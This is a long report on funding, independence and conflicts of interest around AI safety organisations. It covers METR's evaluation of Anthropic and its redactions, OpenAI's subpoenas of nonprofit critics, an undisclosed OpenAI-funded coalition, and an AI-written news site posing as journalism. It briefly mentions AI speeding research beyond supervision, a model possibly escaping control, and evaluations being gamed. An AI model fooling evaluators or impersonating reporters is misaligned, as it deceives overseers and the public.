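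Their money could still have reached METR in other ways. METR names the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a funder, and Dustin Moskovitz is paying for nearly half of that fund's main 2026 round. If METR received a grant in that round, some of it may have been his. METR also takes money from Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds but doesn't identify the donors to those funds. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation in late 2023. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had funded the center, so it may have helped pay for the team's early work. Nobody has published an amount for any of these routes.

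Bass could have made a simpler case by citing other funders on the list. Eric Schmidt of Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn of the Survival and Flourishing Fund were early investors in Anthropic. Jane Street has also invested in Anthropic, though METR's donors at the firm gave as individuals. Money from Anthropic and OpenAI could also have reached METR through the AI Security Institute, because both companies contribute to the institute's Alignment Project. METR does not specify which of the institute's budgets its funding came from.

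Bass is right that some of METR's money comes from people with a stake in Anthropic, but "payroll" is the wrong word, because Anthropic cannot stop Schmidt's or Tallinn's donations. Bass also argued that many of METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did, but the Pew and Packard foundations are decades older than Anthropic and would easily survive its collapse.

### Friends, offices and staff

Gyges's criticism would stand even if none of METR's donors owned AI company shares, because it rests partly on METR's "strong social ties" to AI company staff. METR itself disclosed these ties, and also that its office was in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges credits METR with candour for publishing this but thinks it understates the problem.

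People who eat lunch in the same building as the staff of a company they assess will hear its side of every argument, and may find it unpleasant to publish something that embarrasses a friend. But they are also likely to know more about the company than a stranger. METR says in its fundraising appeal that it needs people who might otherwise work at AI companies, because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models. In a field this small, an evaluator with no friends at any AI company would probably have to hire people who had never worked on frontier models.

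Bass adds that staff "just shuffle between organizations", and some of METR's current researchers fit that description. Ajeya Cotra used to work at Open Philanthropy, where she helped decide which AI safety research to fund. Ryan Greenblatt was chief scientist at Redwood Research, which depends heavily on Open Philanthropy's funding. Tom Cunningham came from OpenAI, where he worked on economic research. Hiring from OpenAI could make METR more lenient or stricter towards the company, depending on why the person left.

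Moves from METR to AI companies are harder to count, because METR's staff list shows only who works there now. METR complains that it has to compete with AI companies for researchers while those companies' pay is "skyrocketing". A METR researcher who might want to work at Anthropic one day has a reason to be tactful now, just as a grant officer at Coefficient does.

Gyges also argues that METR is too small, and that it has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot take back. Amodei's comparison with banking fails on this point, because the law gives government supervisors a right to be in a bank, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If Anthropic withdrew the invitation, METR could protest publicly, which would embarrass a company that has made so much of its openness to outside scrutiny. But METR would lose its access to Anthropic's unreleased models, which is hard to replace.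 METR also conceded, after a review of Anthropic's work in 2025, that its methods at the time would not have held up against a company trying to game them.

### What an accountant would have to do

Gyges's claim that accountants with such ties would have to step aside is roughly right. American rules disqualify an auditor whose spouse, parent, child or sibling has an important accounting or financial job at the client. They don't list former housemates, but they also disqualify an auditor if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt the auditor's impartiality. That general test would at least be relevant to the New York Post's claim that METR employs a former housemate of Amodei's.

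The rules on shares could disqualify more people. Members of an audit team, their spouses and their dependants may not own stock in the client. Most of Anthropic's staff own shares or rights to them, so a METR researcher married to an Anthropic employee would probably have to leave the team. METR mentions "strong social ties" but does not say whether any of them are marriages.

| | Auditor of a US listed company | METR at Anthropic |
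|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company, through a committee of its board | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic |
| Shares in the company | Banned for the audit team, their spouses and dependants | Anthropic's criteria say evaluators should hold no equity |
| Moving to a job at the company | One-year wait for senior financial jobs | No waiting period in METR's summary of its policy |
| If the company limits access | The auditor cannot give the clean opinion that the company needs | METR can report the limits, but Anthropic needs no opinion from it |
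| Who can check the evidence | A regulator that inspects the auditor's files | No outside body has a right to see it |

METR is stricter than auditors about payment. Companies pay their auditors, and the accounting profession has worried for decades that auditors will fear losing a large client, but METR has no fee to lose. It would do worse under the rule that auditors may not audit accounting systems they designed, because METR helped design the kind of policy it now assesses. This is a milder problem than in accounting, since the companies wrote their own versions and METR gains nothing if they turn out well, except perhaps some credit for the idea.

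The last two rows of the table matter most. A listed company that blocks its auditor soon has trouble with regulators and investors, whereas Anthropic would face only bad publicity if it blocked METR. The public rarely sees an auditor's evidence either, but a regulator can see it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's largest test so far was a report of about 100 pages, published on 5 November 2026, on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This speedup matters because an AI system that helps build its successor could advance AI too fast for people to supervise. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power,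 staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic paid nothing but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

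Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to doing well on tests than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent, but described that judgement as substantially uncertain.

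The news agency AP (2026) attributed the finding to "an independent monitoring group". The headline result is poor evidence of METR's independence, because Anthropic was 13 days from selling shares to the public and many investors would have been pleased to hear that its products were improving twice as fast as before.

Other findings were less favorable to Anthropic. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's August account. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, the point at which Anthropic's policy treats the danger as closer.

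METR also compared the public version of the August report with a private one, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

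This is better evidence of independence than the headline, since METR used private access to show that a public statement had been less informative than it could have been. Anthropic also deserves some credit, because it had the right to remove any non-public information but allowed METR to publish the comparison. METR had criticized the company before. In May, METR (2026) published a review which found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the same kind of risk. METR then prepared a second review to cover the company's planned changes, and published both with an account of how they differed.

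None of this rules out a hidden bias. METR's first drafts may have been more severe, and it agreed with the company on whether the July models were dangerous. But an evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic could easily have left these criticisms out.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by describing its redactions. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

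Readers can therefore see roughly where evidence was removed, which they could not do under METR's old non-disclosure agreements. But METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers cannot interpret it for themselves, so they have to rely on METR's judgement. The social ties that Gyges complains about would matter less if anyone could check METR's analysis against the evidence, because a biased reading would be easy to spot.

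On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and technology, wrote to Anthropic asking for the full text of the METR safety report. The company had a week to supply it or justify each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic refused on the last day. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the removed material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that removing it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Her letter justified the redactions as a group rather than individually.

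Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted the case for not publishing commercial secrets, but said this did not justify refusing a parliamentary committee a confidential copy. He also thought that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the fear that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He asked for the confidential copy by 11 December.

His second request is much harder to refuse on the grounds White gave, unless Anthropic thinks the committee would leak. There is a real argument for secrecy beyond the commercial one. If the removed pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could worsen the race that Amodei says he wants to slow. A committee that read them in private would act somewhat like the regulator that inspects auditors' files, though its members would need technical help to judge whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly.

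### Auditors by the end of the year

Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to a White House deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring outside auditors. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that the companies made in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will be choosing their auditors before they know everything the auditors should check.

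In September, Ajeya Cotra had warned of a similar problem in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), which argued that it was too early to talk of auditing AI companies. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed accounting standards. AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that someone could verify in that way, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra thought that standards could not develop while the public had to rely on opaque judgement. Six weeks later, her employer published a report that was missing most of its best evidence.

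METR may count towards Anthropic's promise, since the company describes the accord as covering "auditors or evaluators". But METR names only 25 technical staff on its website, and putting a team of six at each of the six companies would take 36. The companies will therefore need other firms, most of which expect a fee. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, charges AI companies for its work. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as they do in older industries, and sets out rules for managing the resulting conflicts of interest.

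Anthropic does not pay METR, but it has already hired another evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

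## Did OpenAI's rivals pay its nonprofit critics?

In 2025, OpenAI suspected that Elon Musk or Meta was paying nonprofits to oppose its plans, and it subpoenaed documents to find out. No evidence has emerged that either paid for the groups' campaigns. But one group, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, named only some of its backers, so the question remains partly open for that group.

### A lawsuit and a takeover bid

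Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. By then OpenAI had a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. It later planned to restructure so that the nonprofit would be a shareholder in a new for-profit company. Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024, arguing that it had broken the terms on which he gave it money.

Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025) reports that more than 30 former OpenAI employees, several Nobel laureates, and a group of nonprofits and labour organisations also objected in appeals to California's attorney general. In May 2025 OpenAI revised the plan and promised that the nonprofit would control the new company (OpenAI, 2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the restructuring that October, with conditions.

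In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, but its board refused. OpenAI (2025) countersued in April, accusing Musk of a "relentless" campaign of press attacks, harassing legal claims and "a sham bid". Musk had asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to help finance the offer, Fortune (2025) reported from a court filing. According to NDTV, OpenAI said that Zuckerberg did not join. The known link between Musk and Meta was therefore a failed proposal to buy OpenAI, not to pay its critics.

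### What OpenAI demanded

At least seven nonprofits revealed that they had received subpoenas, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025). The groups OpenAI pursued were:

- Encode, a small AI policy group
- The Midas Project, Tyler Johnston's watchdog
- the Future of Life Institute
- the San Francisco Foundation, a charity that makes grants around the Bay Area
- Ekō, which runs public petitions
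- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which had sponsored a California bill against the restructuring

Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) says only that OpenAI tried to serve the coalition, so the company may not have succeeded.

The best-documented case is Encode's. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to the home of its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI served two subpoenas, one on Encode and one on Calvin personally, as Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, describes. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the list of documents the company wanted. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints all nine requests:

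| Subject of the request | Limited to dealings with Musk, Meta or their associates? |
|---|---|
| Musk's part in founding Encode | Yes |
| Coordination over OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| Messages about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| Gifts, loans or investments from Musk | Yes |
| Every funder of Encode, with amounts and dates | No |
| OpenAI's governance and any change to it | No |
| SB 53, a California AI bill | No |
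| Coordination over an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| Musk's bid, or any other bid for OpenAI | No |

Only one of the nine requests was specifically about money from Musk. The request for every funder could also have revealed him, unless he had used an intermediary. But the requests about governance and SB 53 had little to do with money. SB 53, which the legislature was still debating at the time, requires large AI developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Encode had worked on the bill, so a full reply would have shown OpenAI its opponents' private discussions with legislators and former OpenAI employees.

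The subpoena to Johnston covered all of the Midas Project's funding sources and everything the group had on OpenAI's governance and investors, but it did not mention SB 53. He said answering would in effect have meant handing over a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. According to Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, the subpoena to LASST covered two other California bills.

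### OpenAI's reasons

Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer and former chief of staff to California governor Gavin Newsom, said the company wanted to expose conflicts of interest. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, she accused the groups of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". She wanted to know whether their backers held shares in OpenAI's competitors.

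Encode had supported some of Musk's arguments in the lawsuit by filing an amicus brief, a document in which an outsider offers a court its views. Kwon said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and that it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk. He called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation". He said that asking for "all" documents on a subject was normal because lawyers on each side then negotiate over what the recipient will produce.

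Some of this is reasonable. Musk was trying to stop the restructuring and buy the company, and OpenAI's counterclaims gave it a legal interest in who was helping him. It is also plausible that a company would secretly fund a campaign, since OpenAI itself has funded a coalition without making its role clear. But Kwon's point about the word "all" doesn't explain why OpenAI asked for documents on SB 53 or its own governance that did not involve Musk.

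Page, who had worked with several of the groups on a letter against the restructuring, thought Musk's lawsuit was a poor explanation for the subpoenas. Delaware's attorney general had also filed an amicus brief, and Page joked that he expected her to get a subpoena too. LASST, the Midas Project and Ekō had filed nothing in the case, but like Encode, they had campaigned against OpenAI's plans. Page also pointed out that all four groups had publicly criticised Musk, which is at least some evidence that they were not working for him.

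O'Leary's question about shares in competitors is better than the one about Musk and could have produced a more awkward answer. A group with a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, could truthfully deny any connection with Musk even though one of its backers, Jaan Tallinn, has a stake in Anthropic. None of the nine requests to Encode mentions Anthropic, but the request for a full list of funders would have covered gifts from Anthropic's shareholders.

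### What it cost the groups

Encode had three full-time employees, and its founder, Sneha Revanur, was still at university. Calvin called the episode the "most stressful period of my professional life" (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). He had kept quiet about the details until Newsom signed SB 53 because he didn't want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill. Kwon replied that deputies often deliver legal papers as a part-time job, and that the firm had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

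According to The Verge, insurers turned Johnston down, which could stop a small watchdog from working even if it never hands over a document. The groups also needed lawyers, and Page described the expense as "an effective tax on criticism" of OpenAI. A subpoena for private messages could also expose current and former employees who had spoken to Encode in confidence.

The subpoenas upset people at OpenAI as well. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk. The journalist Timothy Lee said he had covered such cases for 20 years and never heard of a company behaving like this. He also suggested that OpenAI might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That became harder to believe after Kwon publicly defended the requests, although he may only have been defending his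 colleagues after the fact.

### Following the money, group by group

The Future of Life Institute is the only one of the seven with a recorded donation from Musk, who gave it $10 million in January 2015 for AI safety research. He helped found OpenAI that year, so he can hardly have meant the gift to harm it. Vitalik Buterin's later gift to the institute, $665 million, was more than 60 times as large. Musk also signed the institute's March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, and started xAI the same year. OpenAI therefore had a fair reason to ask the institute about Musk. This history may also explain why two of OpenAI's requests to Encode listed the institute beside Musk and Meta, as though it might be acting for them.

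Encode's only documented link to Musk is its brief in his lawsuit. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that nobody there had ever spoken to him. According to Page, the brief included information on funding, so OpenAI could have read it to learn who was paying for Encode's part in the case. The brief may not have covered the rest of Encode's budget, which Kwon also wanted to know about.

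It is also unsurprising that a safety group agreed with Musk about this lawsuit, because the restructuring threatened to weaken a nonprofit's control over one of the most powerful AI companies. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* reports that the judge called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, a central legal question in the case.

Asked about Musk's money, Johnston said "man I wish". He, LASST and Ekō had no known tie to Musk, but that doesn't show who did pay for their work. Kwon suspected the Midas Project partly because it was new, but groups often form in response to a new dispute.

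The subpoena to the San Francisco Foundation covered its internal communications about organising and funding, and any ties to Musk. The foundation was unlikely to be a front for him. It belonged to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, and its objections drew on a dispute from the 1990s, when California let nonprofit health insurers become businesses only after they had put their charitable assets into independent foundations. Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI's restructuring departed from that model.

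### The coalition that named only some of its backers

OpenAI had better grounds for suspecting the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. The coalition was new, had hired a well-connected law firm and had sponsored a bill that could have blocked the restructuring. Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* reports that the bill's author soon amended it, without explanation, to deal with aircraft liens (legal claims on planes) instead.

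In the spring of 2025 O'Leary wrote to the coalition's president, Jeffrey Gardner, asking for a meeting and the names of its funders. She said that some of its public positions "echo themes and language" in Musk's campaign. The coalition's spokesperson, Becky Warren, told Politico that Musk was not a funder. She named two funders: the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, and the family of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who died in 2024.

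Both had some connection with Musk's side, though not a financial one. Lessig represented twelve former OpenAI employees who supported Musk's challenge in court, and Balaji's family had appealed to Musk to look into his death. Warren also listed Yann LeCun, then a researcher at Meta, among the coalition's supporters, but his endorsement isn't evidence that Meta paid for anything.

Warren said only that the funders "included" Lessig and the family, and gave no amounts. The coalition was too new to have filed a tax return, and the public version would probably have left out the donors' names anyway. So the public cannot tell whether Lessig and the family paid for most of the lobbying or only a small part.

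OpenAI then filed a complaint with California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying rules. According to ChainCatcher, the company alleged that the coalition might have invented its leader's identity and had failed to report lobbying spending. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* identifies Gardner as a real person who taught students preparing for the law school entrance exam. OpenAI had called him a "prop" hiding the true identity of one of its opponents.

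One of OpenAI's clues was that Gardner lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, said they had named the company after the street's former name and that Musk knew nothing about it. Their explanation discredits the clue but doesn't resolve the lobbying allegation, which would depend on the coalition's spending records.

### What the courts decided

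No known ruling settled whether the nonprofits had to name their funders. Encode objected to the subpoenas and said it would not hand over any documents. In US federal courts, a recipient who objects usually doesn't have to comply unless the other side gets a court order. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon said the two sides' lawyers had exchanged civil messages, and that Calvin's lawyer denied having some of the documents and refused to respond to other requests. In October 2025 he wrote that the time for gathering evidence had ended and that "most of our questions still haven't been answered".

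The closest known ruling came on 29 August 2025. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from gathering more evidence about Musk's takeover bid and any part Meta had played in it, saying this had to wait. The ruling limited OpenAI's search for a link between Musk and Meta but did not rule one out. Law360's list of stories on the case from August 2025 to February 2026 includes no ruling on the nonprofits' subpoenas, though a news service could miss a minor order.

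The trial began in April 2026 and was mainly about whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk, so witnesses had little reason to discuss who funded its critics. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes OpenAI's lawyer questioning Musk about his own donations to OpenAI. OpenAI had announced in 2015 that he would eventually give it as much as $1 billion, and Musk had written in 2023 that he gave $100 million. He testified that the sum was $38 million. That is his largest known gift to an organisation founded out of concern about AI's dangers.

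Bloomberg's account does not mention any payment from Musk to the seven groups. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the next day his lawyers failed to object to a document, which made it possible to introduce evidence about the takeover bid. Such evidence could have shown who worked with Musk on the offer, but paying for a bid is different from paying nonprofits to campaign.

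OpenAI continued to accuse Musk of working against it. Shortly before the trial, Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). EyesOnOpenAI argued in Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) that the trial testimony gave California's attorney general reason to revisit the restructuring deal.

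OpenAI had good opportunities to find proof of payments, so the lack of it is fairly good evidence that Musk did not pay the groups directly. Musk was a party to the case, so the company could ask for his records without going through Encode or Johnston, and his lawyers said that he and xAI had already handed over documents about the bid. If those records had shown payments to the nonprofits, OpenAI would have had strong reason to publicise them while officials were deciding on the restructuring. The lack of proof is much weaker evidence against payments made through an intermediary or by someone with shares in another competitor. Ruling those out would require fuller donor lists, but the groups had good reason to refuse OpenAI's whole request because it also demanded private messages.

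## Has an AI company secretly funded safety campaigners?

In 2026 OpenAI funded a child safety coalition in California that emailed other nonprofits without mentioning the company's role. The emails misled those nonprofits, but no report shows that OpenAI paid any of them. The same year, a vendor for a super PAC that had received money from OpenAI's president used an AI-written news site that attacked AI safety advocates. OpenAI denies funding the super PAC, and nobody has traced the company's money to the site.

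### Two ballot measures become one

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents on media and technology, was OpenAI's opponent before becoming its partner in the child safety campaign. It had co-sponsored a California bill on children's use of chatbots. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology interests fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense then prepared a ballot measure, and OpenAI prepared a competing one. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's measure largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense's added new bans on children using certain AI systems. The measure with more "yes" votes would have won.

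On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a merged measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required chatbot developers to estimate users' ages and protect those who seemed to be under 18. It would also have required independent safety audits and banned advertising aimed at children. Common Sense Media (2026) named both organisations as supporters in a press release, so OpenAI's backing was public from the start.

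Many child safety groups disliked the compromise. In February, Common Cause (2026) and other organisations raised concerns with four committee chairs in the California legislature. A separate group of critics wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed the letter, objected that the measure's protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT, so a limit on lawsuits could have been worth a lot to the company.

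### The coalition that left out its sponsor

The San Francisco Standard exposed the coalition on 1 April. Three OpenAI lawyers had formed a political committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, on 8 January, the day before the joint announcement. OpenAI was its only funder and had pledged $10 million to promote the Act. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026) describes the Standard's findings in detail.

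In February, emails to child safety groups described the ballot measure as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only on an attached flyer, in legally required small print. By March, OpenAI had dropped the measure and was trying to get the legislature to adopt the same rules. The coalition's public affairs firms were asking groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety". The small-print disclosure was gone, and neither the body of these emails nor the coalition's homepage mentioned OpenAI.

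The principles closely resembled the legislation OpenAI had backed, according to Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*. The Standard described them as vague and mostly uncontroversial, which may be why groups signed so readily. A children's charity could agree with all of them and still not want to join a campaign run by an AI company. The emails also named members of the state Assembly as collaborators, but they told the Standard they had not discussed any bill with the coalition.

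The coalition listed fourteen member organisations when it went public on 17 March. Two resigned after learning of OpenAI's role, and a third member learned of it only when the Standard called. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, found out beforehand and refused to join because he did not want OpenAI to "write their own rules". Another nonprofit leader called the emails "pretty misleading" but did not call them a lie.

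### What OpenAI paid for

OpenAI almost certainly paid, but the known recipient is the coalition it created. Wilkins's article describes only requests for the nonprofits' endorsement, although its headline describes the company as secretly funding their work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* notes that there is no precise breakdown of how the coalition used the money, so it could have paid one of its members. The committee has to report its spending to the state, and any such payment should appear in those reports.

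The secrecy was less complete than the headlines suggest, because OpenAI had disclosed its sponsorship to the state more than two months before the Standard's report. On 22 January Ann O'Leary, the OpenAI lawyer who had accused the company's critics of dodging questions about their funders, signed OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a public form on which the committee's name includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". But the coalition still misled the groups it approached, since a charity worker who reads that Common Sense is the sponsor has no reason to search a state database for another one.

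OpenAI had almost total control of the committee, since its lawyers set it up and it supplied all the money. It had less control over the policy, because Common Sense Media had written the merged measure. It had no formal control over the member groups, which were free to leave, and two did. The groups' policies probably changed little, as they already wanted rules to protect children. OpenAI gained the use of their names, which some would have refused if they had known OpenAI was behind the request.

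Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate influence on politics, told the Standard that the coalition's website met the "classic definition of astroturfing". Astroturfing means presenting a sponsored campaign as a spontaneous movement of citizens. The March emails fit that description because they presented the effort as community-led.

Some critics suggested a further motive. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also heads a company that sells age verification. Zukas identifies the product as World ID, which checks biometric data. This motive is plausible but speculative. The Act required developers to estimate a user's age range, which they can do without buying a biometric service. The limit on lawsuits would have helped OpenAI more directly.

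OpenAI had not answered Gizmodo's request for comment when the article appeared. In a June post about political advocacy, quoted by Obsolete, the company wrote that its policy views "should be judged by what we say and do publicly". That standard is hard to apply to a campaign whose emails didn't name the company. OpenAI (2026) has since lobbied openly on the same subject, writing to Newsom on its own letterhead in August to support SB 1119, another bill on children and chatbots.

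### A news site without reporters

In April 2026 a "Michael Chen" from a news site called The Wire by Acutus emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode to ask for comments on an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen had already chosen the article's title and would accept only written answers. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project. OpenAI had subpoenaed both men the year before.

In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston reports that he could find no sign of a Michael Chen at Acutus. The site had published 94 articles in under four months without naming any editor or reporter. Software for detecting AI-written text classed 69 percent of them as entirely AI-generated and another 28 percent as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's own code was stronger evidence. It included a "Generate Story Draft" button and a place to suggest questions for an "AI interviewer".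 The automated reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, and the site published them anyway.

About 15 percent of the articles concerned AI. They criticised Anthropic and states that regulate AI, and blamed journalists and campaigners for violence against OpenAI. One article was about John Sherman, an AI safety advocate who had said on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus named his video business's clients and reported asking each whether it would keep working with him, which could have cost him his income.

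PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI, was another target. Its *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes an email that Chen sent in February about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". After an attack on Altman's home, Acutus associated AI safety advocates with "anti-technology extremism".

Johnston's case that money connected with OpenAI paid for this depends on a chain of relationships:

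| Step | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, ran Acutus | Its president, Patrick Hynes, wrote or reposted two of the four posts on X that linked to the site; articles favoured the firm's clients | Probable, but circumstantial |
| Novus worked for Targeted Victory, a political consulting firm | Novus's published client list | Documented |
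| Targeted Victory had ties to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation | Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded the super PAC | Documented |
| Someone working for Leading the Future used Acutus | The super PAC's own statement | Admitted, though it denies knowing at the time |
| OpenAI paid for it | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to the super PAC | Unproven, and OpenAI denies funding the group |

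The evidence for the first step is stronger than the table shows. Acutus published an article attacking the companies that manage drug benefits ten days before President Trump signed a law on those companies. Its internal source log listed statements from PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' lobby, though the article quoted nobody from PhRMA. Novus lists PhRMA as a client. Acutus also quoted Hynes as a housing expert without mentioning any connection between him and the site.

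Leading the Future replied that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge" and that it had ended the vendor's contract, according to Obsolete. The reply confirms that someone the super PAC paid had used Acutus, which Johnston had only inferred. It does not show who ordered the articles about Encode and PauseAI, or whether anyone at the super PAC approved them.

OpenAI's denial was broader. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company had given no funding or other support to Leading the Future or its sister nonprofit, Build American AI. OpenAI describes Brockman's donations as personal. But according to Obsolete, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist in June. OpenAI denied that too. A text message is weaker evidence than a payment record, and even a confirmed donation to the super PAC would not prove that OpenAI knew about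 Acutus.

Johnston was more careful than some who repeated the story. He wrote that OpenAI's super PAC "appears" to be funding the site and prefaced his conclusion with "If I'm right". PauseAI wrote that the trail of ownership appeared to lead back to OpenAI, although Johnston's evidence concerned funding and pointed to Novus as the operator. Futurism called the link "not a smoking gun". Acutus also promoted the drug and cryptocurrency industries and several Republican Senate candidates, which suggests a simpler explanation, that Novus may have built a cheap service for all its clients, including allies of AI companies.

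Johnston has a stake in the story, since he campaigns against OpenAI's conduct and says an anonymous account linked to the same political network attacked him. One reader reasonably told him that he should disclose who writes and funds his publication, Model Republic.

Few people seem to have read Acutus. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) called the site a "dismal failure" with almost no traffic, and reported in August that it had published nothing since Johnston exposed it. The site did deceive some of the people it contacted, including Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, who gave it quotes believing that independent journalists ran it.

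### Recipients or targets?

Neither the child safety campaign nor Acutus fits the general accusation that AI companies pay AI safety organisations to spread fear. OpenAI's coalition asked children's charities to endorse rules on chatbots that OpenAI supported. Acutus attacked people who wanted stricter regulation. Its targets were Encode and PauseAI, which campaign about severe risks from AI.

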